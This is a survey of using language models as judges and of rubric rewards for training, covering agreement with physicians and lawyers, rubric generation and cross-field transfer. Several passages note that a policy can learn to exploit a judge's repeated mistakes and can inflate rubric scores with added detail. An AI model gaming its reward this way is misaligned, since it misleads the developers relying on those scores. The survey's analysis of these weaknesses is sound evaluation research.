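A developer who accepts machine-made labels has little reason to borrow a judge from another field. In a separate experiment on science, a probe scored 0.767 when trained on 50 questions, 0.805 when trained on 100, and 0.834 when trained on 1,000. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 responses for the probe they later used as a reward, and the 3,766 verdicts cost about $2.43. But a physician who spent one minute on each verdict would need about 63 hours to produce the same number.

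The probe also worked as a reward for training. A policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe improved from 0.232 to 0.643 on the science rubrics, as scored by GPT-4o. A policy trained with the written answers of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.594, and the judging took almost 11 times as long. The larger probes agreed slightly better with GPT-4o's labels but produced weaker policies, which scored 0.588 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.506 with the 8-billion one. Choosing a judge only by its agreement with the labels would therefore have led to the worst of these policies. The researchers suggest that the larger probes gave too many attempts nearly full marks, which left GRPO with smaller differences to learn from.

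Changing the source of the responses lowered the probe's score more than changing the field did. When the researchers added science answers from two models the probe hadn't seen, its score fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Half of the responses in the original test were reference answers and half came from one Qwen model, so the probe may have partly learned to tell a reference answer from a Qwen answer instead of checking the criterion. This matters in practice because a policy's style changes throughout training.

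*JudgePanel* reports a similar weakness in models trained specifically to judge. Skywork-Critic-70B scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model, on the RewardBench benchmark (90.45% to 89.87%). But it scored much lower on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content (74.50% to 85.17%). The general model also had a better average ranking across four benchmarks than every existing specialised judge. Training a model to judge can evidently teach it patterns that work on one benchmark but fail on another.

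In *JudgePanel*, Amazon researchers adapted their own 14-billion-parameter judge with a few hundred labelled examples resembling each benchmark. Accuracy rose from 74.45% to 77.93% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and by 1 to 2.5 points on the other three benchmarks. Gains appeared with 200 examples and levelled off beyond 500. The judge already had most of its advantage over its rivals before this adaptation. The benchmarks overlap in subject and don't represent individual professions, so the experiment is better evidence that a judge benefits from examples resembling its test than that 500 examples would prepare it for a new profession.

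### How often judges agree with physicians

Healthcare has the most evidence on whether general judges agree with specialists. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 that reported a simple rate of agreement with experts, the rate ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

Some of that agreement is luck. If most responses are acceptable, a judge and a physician who both approve nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

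kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In one of the studies, a judge agreed with experts 80% of the time, but kappa was only 0.59, which implies that they would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance. The median kappa in the ten studies that reported it was 0.78.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies, 43 of which used a judge without medical specialisation. Agreement depended on the task. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, from 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured assessments, and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges combine different statistics, so they are only a rough guide, but the review by Li, Li and colleagues contains a like-for-like comparison. Judges agreed with experts 89% of the time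 when checking statements in hospital summaries, and 73% of the time when marking mental-health counselling. So a judge that works in one part of medicine may not work in another. Only two of the 49 studies tested for differences between medical specialties.

The evidence behind these figures is thin. Of the 49 studies, 13 involved no human experts, and the rest typically used three. More than half relied only on models from OpenAI's GPT family. If a model from the same family wrote the responses, the judge may have the same gaps in knowledge and accept incorrect answers. A small panel of physicians could easily miss this, since the errors would be rare and the responses fluent.

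### Physicians' disagreement as a ceiling

Physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, which limits how well any judge can score. On HealthBench, macro-F1 ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between the judge and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. On MedHELM, another collection of medical tests, a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). Li, Akhtar and colleagues treat agreement between clinicians as a ceiling on a judge's performance.

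A judge model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 70% of physicians would mark a criterion as met and 30% would not. Two physicians chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random physician 70% of the time, the highest rate any judge can reach. It can do this without knowing more medicine than any of the physicians. A judge that reaches only 58% is still well short of the best possible score.

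A judge model's measured agreement with experts can also depend heavily on how their verdicts are combined into a reference. In a study covered by Li, Li and colleagues, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. Matching at least one expert gets easier as the panel grows, so the 83% figure is weak evidence that the judge gives the verdict most experts would.

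Equal agreement also doesn't make a judge interchangeable with a physician. Physicians' mistakes partly cancel out across a panel, whereas a judge can repeat the same mistake on every response, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

### When the field reads a criterion differently

Some criteria are worded the same in every field but differ in meaning. "Contains no unsupported claims" makes sense for a lease memo, a news summary or a clinical note, but in a clinical note, the patient's symptoms can support a diagnosis that nobody said aloud.

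In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Augnito tested this on model-written notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations. They told a judge model to mark any claim as a hallucination if the conversation didn't state it directly. It flagged 35.2% of claims on average, compared with 10.4% for human annotators.

Many of the extra flags were for ordinary clinical writing. In one conversation, a patient took Zestril for his blood pressure, and the judge rejected "lisinopril", the drug's generic name. It also rejected "postprandial pain" for pain "after I eat". The patient had burning stomach pain, had taken ibuprofen daily for six months and had a father with ulcers, and the doctor ordered a test for the bacterium that causes them. The note listed peptic ulcer disease as a diagnosis, which the judge counted as invented because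 the doctor never used those words.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions to allow paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would make. They also let the judge look up medical terms and drug names. The average fell to 9.1%. The original model had followed its instructions, so the drop doesn't show that it lacked medical knowledge. The researchers made both changes together, so the drop also doesn't show which one worked. Similar averages don't prove that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims.

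The line between inference and invention is still hard to draw, even with better instructions. The sample note gives the same patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, but he had said only that he smoked for about 15 years. Someone with clinical training has to decide whether assuming a pack a day is acceptable before the judge can apply that decision.

A judge can also be far too lenient. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in a practice case. The official committee marked the scripts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis:

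| Script written by | Committee's mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The widest gap was in the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every script 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every script 28. The committee had found provisions that didn't apply and others that didn't exist. The marks for language were much closer. The committee gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and GPT-4o gave each script 8. The writing had at first misled the committee too. The committee noted that GPT-4.1's script looked like a genuine ruling until one read it carefully.

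The effect of such marks depends on how a developer uses them. GPT-4o's marks would be badly misleading as a test of readiness, because all three scripts pass when all three should fail. In GRPO, the inflation would disappear, because the method compares each attempt with the group average. If the GPT-4.1, Claude and Bielik scripts were attempts by one policy, the committee's marks would produce advantages of about +1.0, +0.4 and −1.4 respectively, and GPT-4o's would produce +0.2, +1.1 and −1.3. Both sets of marks would discourage the Bielik script, but GPT-4o's would reinforce the Claude script far more than the better GPT-4.1 script. GPT-4o put those two scripts only two marks apart out of 100, but GRPO would magnify that gap into almost a full standard deviation.

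Reference answers made judges more accurate on the Chinese legal pairs, so it's surprising that the correct analysis didn't help more here. The marking criteria may be part of the reason, because a heading such as "legal provisions" leaves the judge to check every citation and decide how serious each error is. A criterion that named the article the judgment should have applied would have left the judge much less to decide. The result also comes from an older model and only three scripts, so it is a warning about one judge and one exam rather than an estimate of how current models mark law.

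In both cases, the instructions left out much of the standard that the experts were using. Written guidance can correct some of this. Li, Li and colleagues describe an automatic examiner for medical students that marked generously until its developers told it to be stricter. The developer needs experts who can notice that the marks are wrong and explain why, but doesn't need a new judge.

### Checking a fact and exercising taste

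More capable models are usually better at checking stated criteria. In the science test, the Qwen3 models' written verdicts improved steadily with size, and larger models were also better at choosing between legal responses. But capable models still struggle with some tasks. GPT-5.2 had the lowest agreement rate among the 13 healthcare studies, at 66%, on the narrow task of deciding whether a biomedical term matched a database entry exactly, too broadly, too narrowly or not at all. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts but only 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. A judge that does well on ordinary material may still miss the rare errors that a developer most needs it to catch.

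A judge model that reads well enough will correctly apply a criterion such as "names the break clause", because the answer is in the text. Judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing takes taste, which is a different skill. That judgment depends on a prediction about work that nobody has done yet, and two proposals can be equally accurate and clear when only one is promising.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human. The human figure probably overstates how often researchers agree on ordinary proposals, because the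 benchmark excluded the pairs they found hardest.

With 92 pairs, a score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The gap between the model and the human estimate is too large to dismiss as margin of error. One model's score can't show whether research taste improves with general capability, but it shows that a model can be highly capable at other work and still judge research proposals worse than experienced researchers do.

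Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of taste, because the proposal the researchers prefer might not prove the more fruitful one. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) instead uses what happened after publication. It scores papers in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance with an index built from publication data, using the same weights in all six disciplines. Ten models judged how innovative the papers were. They generally did better with tools for looking up bibliometric data than with no tools or an ordinary web search, although GPT-5.6 Sol's results fell sharply in one of the tool-based runs.

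The improvement may have little to do with taste. The judge could look up part of the score, because its tools supply bibliometric data and the index that defines the right answer is made from such data. It couldn't do this for a new proposal, which has no publication record. Uniform weights also assume that innovation shows up the same way in mathematics as in medicine, and people in those fields should judge whether it does.

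A developer can make some questions of taste easier by dividing them into parts that a judge can check. For example, the developer might replace the question of whether a proposal is promising with more specific ones, such as whether it names a result that would prove the idea wrong, or whether a simpler experiment could answer the same question. An ordinary judge is more likely to apply criteria like these correctly, if their writer knows which ones distinguish a promising proposal from a merely tidy one.

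## Can a model write the criteria that experts would write?

A model can write medical criteria good enough for training another model, but model-written rubrics still rank answers quite differently from expert-written ones. With one of the strongest current methods, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Experts are still needed, mainly to notice what the model's draft leaves out and to supply the material the model draws on.

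Judge models do best when the criteria spell out the specialist knowledge, so someone has to supply it. If a model could do that for any field, a developer entering a new profession could generate thousands of rubrics in an afternoon, and most of the rebuilding would take little effort.

### Ways to generate a rubric

The simplest method is to ask a model for the criteria. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) told Qwen3-14B to act as a physician and write criteria with positive and negative points for questions from HealthBench. In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians' rubric rewards telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and deducts 10 points for recommending steam from boiled eucalyptus for a fever. The model's ten criteria covered urgency and transfer to a hospital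 but neither of these details.

A developer can also give the model a good and a bad response and ask what separates them. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues give the example of a request to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The model compares the two and writes the criterion that a response should keep the original meaning while negating it. The model then judges the pair again using its own rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if it leads to the wrong choice.

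This check is only as reliable as the preferences it is based on. *OpenRubrics* used two general reward models to choose the better response to its scientific and medical questions, so the rubrics for those questions explain the models' preferences rather than a physician's.

Another approach is to derive the rubric from a document. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), a model writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric from a passage of existing text. Other researchers extract rubrics from research papers. The document can supply knowledge that the model lacks, but the comparison with physicians' rubrics didn't test this because it used HealthBench questions, which have no source document.

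Finally, a developer can train a model to write rubrics. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, training it on the rubrics that passed their check. The trained model can write a rubric from the task alone, without a pair of responses to compare.

### Rubricon, step by step

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, combine drafting, contrast and repeated correction without training a generator. Their pipeline, released in October 2026, begins with eight sample answers to the task, five from a stronger model (GPT-5.1 in the main experiments) and three from a weaker one (Llama-3.1-8B). GPT-5.1 reads the task, the stronger model's answers and any expert material, and drafts five separate rubrics. A judge model marks the eight answers against every criterion, and the program calculates each criterion's "edge":

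edge = share of the stronger model's answers that meet it − share of the weaker model's answers that meet it

Suppose four of the five stronger lease memos name the break clause and one of the three weaker memos does. That criterion has an edge of 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. If three of the five stronger memos use plain language and all three weaker ones do, that criterion has an edge of −0.40. The program keeps the draft with the highest average edge.

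The next stage looks for missing criteria in four ways:

- The model takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- It breaks the task into separate requirements and writes a criterion for any that the rubric doesn't cover.
- It writes deliberately bad answers that might still score well. A reviewer model that can't see the rubric lists their faults, and the faults become new criteria.
- It writes an answer that meets every criterion, and the reviewer lists what a good answer would still need.

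The last stage removes a criterion as misleading if its edge is below −0.10 or if a model judges that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy it. The program then adds and prunes criteria once more.

One HealthBench question is about a friend whose throat swelled after eating peanuts. The first draft of the criteria had a correlation of 0.61 with the physicians' ranking, which fell to 0.42 after criteria were added and rose to 0.93 after pruning. Pruning removed criteria that an answer can meet by saying almost nothing, such as not reassuring the user that the problem can be managed at home. Changes this large also show that one task with eight answers can prove little.

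Across four benchmarks, choosing the best of the five drafts raised the average correlation only from 0.359 to 0.364. The first round of additions and pruning raised it to 0.408, and the second to 0.428. In the first round, the deliberately bad answers produced the largest single gain. Merging all five drafts gave 0.402, but required 103 criteria per task instead of 32.

The edge calculation assumes that the more capable model writes the better answer. That assumption is usually safe when the models differ in capability as much as GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B. It is less safe on questions of style, where experts sometimes dislike the polished prose that capable models produce. If the stronger model has a fault that experts care about and that the weaker model lacks, the pipeline will delete the criterion that penalizes it.

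### What a correlation of 0.4 means

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on new answers from eight models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 4.6. The same judge scored the answers with the generated rubric and with the expert's, which gave two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation compares them. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

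Here n is the number of answers. Suppose the expert's rubric ranks eight answers from 1 to 8, and the generated rubric ranks the same answers 5, 1, 3, 8, 2, 4, 7 and 6. The squared differences add up to 50, so ρ = 1 − 300/504, or 0.40. The generated rubric ranks the expert's first choice fifth and the expert's fourth choice last. It orders 18 of the 28 pairs of answers (64%) the same way as the expert's rubric, compared with 50% for guessing.

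The table gives the average correlation on four benchmarks. ProfBench covers finance, consulting and physics; ACE covers consumer questions about shopping, food, gaming and home repairs; and PRBench covers finance and law.

| Method | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics, a trained generator | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| QSRG, a trained generator | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.172 |
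| QSRG with extra context | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.279 |
| A coding agent choosing its own procedure | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 |
| RRD, which splits broad criteria into finer ones | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 |
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 |

Rubricon has the highest score in every column, but its lead over RRD on ProfBench means little, because the test had only 28 tasks and the standard error is about 0.08.

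The trained generators' scores vary most by field. OpenRubrics scored 0.276 on consumer questions but only 0.071 on finance and law. However, the two generators received only the task, while Rubricon, RRD and the agent also received sample answers and any expert material. With the same context, QSRG's score rose by 0.13 on PRBench and 0.11 on HealthBench, though it fell on ProfBench. The generators are also much smaller than GPT-5.1. The table is weak evidence against training a generator, but better evidence that a generator trained on general data can't be relied on in a new field.

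Rubricon did best on PRBench, where it also had the most expert help. For each task there, the pipeline received an expert's step-by-step reasoning, which already contains much of what a rubric needs. On HealthBench it received a physician's sample answer. On ProfBench and ACE it had no expert material and still reached 0.424 and 0.385, so the method doesn't depend entirely on such help.

Some of the correlation may come from differences in the models' general ability rather than from a match with the experts' criteria. The eight models differed widely in ability, and a rubric that rewards thorough answers will tend to rank the better models higher in any field. In training, all the answers in a group come from the same policy, so the rubric has to detect smaller differences.

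### How far apart are two experts?

A correlation of 0.4 would be impressive if two experts' rubrics for the same task correlated at 0.5, and poor if they correlated at 0.9. Tkachenko and colleagues had only one expert rubric per task, so they couldn't make this comparison. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer in *RubricBench*, where two annotators independently wrote versions of each rubric. But a senior reviewer then merged the versions, keeping the criteria they shared, so the benchmark's rubrics don't show how differently the two versions would have ranked the same answers.

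Less direct comparisons suggest that experts would fall well short of 1. In *Exposía* (2026), pairs of university instructors graded students' research proposals on the same 36 criteria, and their scores correlated at only 0.27 on average. However, they were applying shared criteria rather than writing their own, and marks on single criteria are noisier than totals. The American lawyers in *JudgmentBench* matched their colleagues' majority choice 66% of the time, close to the 64% in the example above, although all their documents came from one model and were probably harder to tell apart.

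HealthBench, which includes answers written by physicians, contains a more direct sign of disagreement. When Dhole had a judge model score these answers against the physicians' rubrics, they averaged only 37% of the available points. Physicians evidently apply a different standard when they list everything an ideal answer should contain than when they answer a patient. An expert rubric is therefore one expert's demanding view of the task, and a generated rubric that differs from it isn't always wrong.

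### Faults in experts' rubrics

Some expert rubrics are faulty. Tkachenko and colleagues left out ProfBench's chemistry tasks because the rubrics had vague criteria and inconsistent rules about numerical precision. They also dropped tasks with fewer than ten expert criteria from every benchmark except ACE. Their correlations therefore measure agreement with the better expert rubrics.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine faults, including subjective wording, missing criteria, duplicates, criteria that combine several requirements, and weights that don't match importance. To check the weights, they ask a panel whether each criterion is essential and calculate a content validity ratio, a measure that Charles Lawshe introduced in 1975:

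ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

If all five members of a panel call the break clause essential, it scores (5 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5, or 1. If only one calls plain language essential, it scores −0.6. A sound rubric should therefore give the break clause more weight. In 10 of 48 expert rubrics for professional and computing tasks, the more essential criteria tended to get less weight, so a response could fail the most important ones and still score well.

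However, the panel was GPT-5.5 playing five specialists, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic, so the finding shows only that a model disagreed with the experts' priorities in a fifth of these rubrics. Human specialists would have to judge which was right.

Models are also poor at finding faults in rubrics by reading them. Aich and colleagues took 60 expert rubrics and damaged copies of them, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier using measurements such as the validity ratio did better, at 75.0%, but it compared each damaged rubric with the original, which a developer checking a new rubric wouldn't have. A developer who let a model repair experts' rubrics unsupervised might damage many good ones.

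### What models leave out

The clearest evidence of a gap between human and model criteria comes from *RubricBench*, which contains 1,147 pairs of responses on general questions, science, coding, instruction-following and safety. Zhang and colleagues gave the same judges either no rubric, a rubric that the judge had written itself, or a human one:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
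|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human rubrics added 22 to 28 points across the seven judges tested. The judges' ability to apply criteria can't explain the gap, because human evaluators also did worse with rubrics written by Gemini. On a sample of 100 pairs, they chose correctly 61% of the time with Gemini's rubrics and 92% of the time with human rubrics.

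The model-written rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but some may be sensible criteria that the annotators left out.

The omissions are more serious. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured a response that assumed 3% over one that asked. Another user wanted code to convert every possible SQL database query into a different format. The human rubric required the response to say that covering every case was unrealistic, while the model's rubric required particular programming libraries. In both examples the model accepted the request as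 written, when the important thing was to notice a problem with it. A lawyer faces the same kind of request when a client asks for an unenforceable clause.

Extra computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 58.0% with its own full rubrics, scored 75.4% with only two criteria taken at random from each human rubric.

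The benchmark exaggerates the gap for ordinary tasks, because the researchers selected pairs in which the worse response looked better or the reasoning was flawed. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields, so the results are better evidence about understanding what a user needs than about medicine or law. Rubricon's much more elaborate procedure reached only 59.8% on the same benchmark, even with close scores excluded. It used GPT-5.1, which is about a year old, and newer models may do better. But the gap was 27 points with GPT-4o-mini's own rubrics and still 22 with Gemini 3 Pro's, so earlier progress in general ability had closed little of it.

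### Borrowing from similar questions

A developer can show a model what experts look for by giving it rubrics they wrote for similar questions. For each of 300 health questions, Dhole retrieved the 20 most similar questions from the rest of HealthBench and gave Qwen3-14B the physicians' rubrics for them. Scores from the resulting rubrics correlated at 0.545 with scores from the physicians' own rubrics, compared with 0.466 when the model saw 20 random examples and 0.426 when it saw none. Retrieval also did better than training the generator on physicians' rubrics, which gave a correlation of 0.457. The share of physicians' criteria with no close match in the generated rubric fell from 56% to 41%.

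The 0.545 isn't comparable with Rubricon's 0.388 on the same benchmark. Dhole scored one answer to each question and compared the scores across questions. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked several answers to the same question, which is closer to what GRPO needs.

Retrieval didn't remove some basic errors. For the woman in labour, the new rubric was more specific about danger signs and transport, but it assigned −10 points to a criterion that begins "Avoids recommending unsafe or unproven interventions". A judge that follows the scoring rule literally will subtract 10 points from every safe answer. The rubric written without examples had several such reversals, which may be why the physicians' answers averaged slightly below zero on rubrics of that kind. Someone without medical training could correct the reversed signs, but would have to read the rubric to find them.

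Retrieval also needs a collection of expert rubrics from the same field. It can reduce the number of rubrics physicians have to write for the next thousand questions, but it does little for a developer whose field has none. Even within a field, the examples may have to come from similar tasks. Tkachenko and colleagues gave their generator expert rubrics from other tasks in the same benchmark and saw no improvement, perhaps because the tasks differed too much or the instructions were already detailed.

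*Health-SCORE* reuses criteria across questions, selecting the relevant ones for each question from a shared set. Policies trained this way did better than policies trained on generated rubrics, and about as well as those trained on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics. They also did better on a second medical benchmark with differently designed rubrics. Criteria can evidently transfer between questions within medicine, but medical questions differ much less from each other than they do from legal ones.

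### Training on experts' rubrics and on models' rubrics

Agreement with an expert's ranking is an indirect test. A developer mainly wants to know whether a policy trained on model-written rubrics turns out worse than the same policy trained on experts' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues report only that Rubricon's rubrics produced a better policy than RRD's on HealthBench (0.739 against 0.708). Two other studies made the comparison with physicians' rubrics. The table gives the share of points that the trained policies earned on HealthBench:

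| Policy and study | Physicians' rubrics | Model-written, no expert guidance | Model-written, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gunjal and colleagues | 34.8% | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, *EvoRubrics* | 27.8% | 34.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, *EvoRubrics* | 38.3% | not tested | 42.3% |

The guidance in the first row was a reference answer. Six models wrote rubrics without one. The best model's rubrics led to the score of 34.2%, and the others' led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. Even without guidance, a model's rubrics lowered the policy's score by at most a few points.

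*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubrics during training. At each step, the policy writes several answers, a generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer against every rubric. The method rewards the generator for rubrics that spread the scores out, cover varied qualities, resemble the physicians' rubric and help the policy revise its answers. The version without guidance drops the comparison with the physicians' rubric and measures revisions against the generator's own criteria.

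Physicians' rubrics came last in both *EvoRubrics* comparisons, even though the final test also used physicians' rubrics and should have favoured them. *EvoRubrics* attributes this to fixed criteria, which can be too hard for a policy early in training and too easy later. Either way, the answers get similar scores and GRPO has little to learn from, so even a rubric that describes good medicine very well can train a small model poorly.

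The result is tentative because Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once and on small models. The physicians' guidance also mattered more than the table suggests. On a second medical benchmark, the policy trained without it fell from 45.7% to 41.7%, while the policy trained with it reached 60.5%. Without an outside standard, the rubrics apparently drifted towards qualities that raised scores on one test and lowered them on another.

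All of these comparisons come from medicine, where models have trained on an enormous amount of published guidance. They provide little evidence about fields that rely mostly on unwritten standards, such as what a particular court expects in a filing.

### Writing, correcting or supplying material

Even projects that argue for expert rubrics may have a model write the first draft. *Xpertbench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, warns that a judge using model-written criteria may reward answers that resemble its own style. Yet Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts its rubrics from an expert's reference answer. Experts then rewrite the criteria and set the weights, a second expert reviews every rubric, and senior experts recheck about 30% of the tasks. The results come only from the finished rubrics, so they don't show how much the experts' changes improved the drafts.

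Tkachenko and colleagues also recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, which they expect to take much less time than writing them from scratch. They work for Handshake AI, which sells expert-made training data and so has a commercial interest in keeping experts involved. But their correlations of around 0.4 support the advice.

Supplying source material is probably the contribution that takes an expert the least effort, and the medical results suggest that it can replace much of the work of writing criteria. It works less well when several answers are acceptable. Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare answers with an expert's response and turn the differences into criteria, and the resulting criteria required the expert's particular choices. If two negotiating strategies are sound, an expert has to say so, or the rubric will penalise whichever one the reference response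 leaves out.

Experts correcting a model's draft can strike out a bad criterion more easily than they can notice a missing one, and missing criteria were the larger problem in *RubricBench*. An expert who starts from a fluent list of 30 items may approve it without noticing that it lacks the deciding criterion. A developer could reduce this risk by asking the expert, before showing the draft, to name the two or three things a good answer must get right. Since two randomly chosen human criteria were more useful to Gemini 3 Flash than a complete rubric of its own, a few chosen by an expert could be more useful than a long review of the draft.

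## Does training on one field's rubrics improve work in another?

Training a model on one field's rubrics often raises its scores in another field. The model seems to carry over mostly general habits, such as covering every requirement and finishing the job, and shows little sign of gaining knowledge of the new field. These habits don't always help. In one medical experiment, training led a model to meet more criteria but made its answers much less suitable for the people asking.

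### Research plans in three fields

In the most direct test, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025) trained models to write research plans. Each task gives the model a goal and constraints, and the model has to propose a method in at most 750 words. One goal, drawn from a machine learning paper, is to improve the documentation that language models read before they use a software tool. Some of the criteria in its rubric repeat what the goal asks for, such as full automation. Others cover things a good planner would think of unprompted, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

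Language models, not scientists, wrote these criteria. Llama-4-Maverick used each paper to write the goal, a reference solution and 15 criteria, and Claude 4 Sonnet narrowed the criteria to ten. The judge was a copy of the policy model, Qwen3-30B, from before training, and it had access to the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, it listed any of seven general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan broke. The guidelines ask for a plan that is complete, specific, free of overlooked flaws, well justified, economical, ethical and consistent. A criterion counted as met only if the judge listed no violations. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty for exceeding the word limit.

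Goel and colleagues trained one policy on machine learning papers, one on medical papers and one on preprints from arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. The preprints covered eight subjects, from physics to economics. Three leading models of the time then graded the policies' plans, including plans in fields a policy hadn't trained on.

The medical policy scored 15% higher than the untrained model on machine learning goals and 17.5% higher on arXiv goals. These relative gains are about as large as the policies' gains in their own fields, which the paper reports as 10–15% in one place and 12–22% in another. On arXiv goals, the medical policy beat the policy trained on arXiv papers.

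One way to read such results is to split a policy's gain in its own field into two parts:

own-field gain = gain that a policy from another field also makes + field bonus

On physics and economics, the policy trained on arXiv preprints scored lower than the medical policy. If rubric training mainly taught the subject, the arXiv policy should have scored much higher. Goel and colleagues suspect that unreviewed preprints made poorer training material. If so, the quality of the papers mattered more than their field. They conclude that the policies learned what is desirable in research plans generally, which made the plans more thorough, sound and detailed.

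### What the experts checked

The study also includes an unusually careful check by people. Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 machine learning goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement. They preferred the trained policy's plan 70% of the time, and on the 33 goals where all three agreed, the trained policy won 31. They also rated 84% of the extracted criteria as necessary for a good plan. Their answers to more specific questions were less uniform:

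| Question | Experts choosing the trained policy's plan |
|---|---|
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

One would expect experts to rate a policy this way if it had learned to be thorough. Its plans covered and tested more, but they were harder to carry out.

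However, these experts judged machine learning plans from the policy trained on machine learning. They didn't judge the medical policy's plans, so the cross-field result depends on the model graders. When the graders voted on the pairs the experts had judged, their agreement with the experts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

If graders and experts each preferred the trained plan for 70% of goals, they would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), and a kappa of 0.297 would mean that they agree about 70% of the time. A grader that always chose the trained plan, without reading either plan, would also agree with the experts 70% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

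Averaging over hundreds of plans removes the graders' random errors, which is why Goel and colleagues trust the totals more than the single verdicts. It doesn't remove a preference that the graders share. If all three give higher scores to detailed plans, a policy that learns to add detail will score higher in every field, whether or not a physicist or an economist would think its plans were better. The 750-word limit prevents a policy from raising its scores by writing ever longer plans, but it can still fit more detail within the limit.

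### General guidelines and specific criteria

Goel and colleagues also trained a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, with parts of the scoring method removed. Claude 4 Sonnet graded the results by the full method:

| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Specific criteria, without the guidelines | 19.8% |
| General guidelines, without the specific criteria | 20.9% |
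| Both | 29.7% |

The full method gained 17.7 points, compared with 8.9 for the guidelines alone and 7.8 for the specific criteria alone. The two partial gains add up to 16.7 points, almost the full amount, which suggests that the policy learned mostly different things from the guidelines and the criteria.

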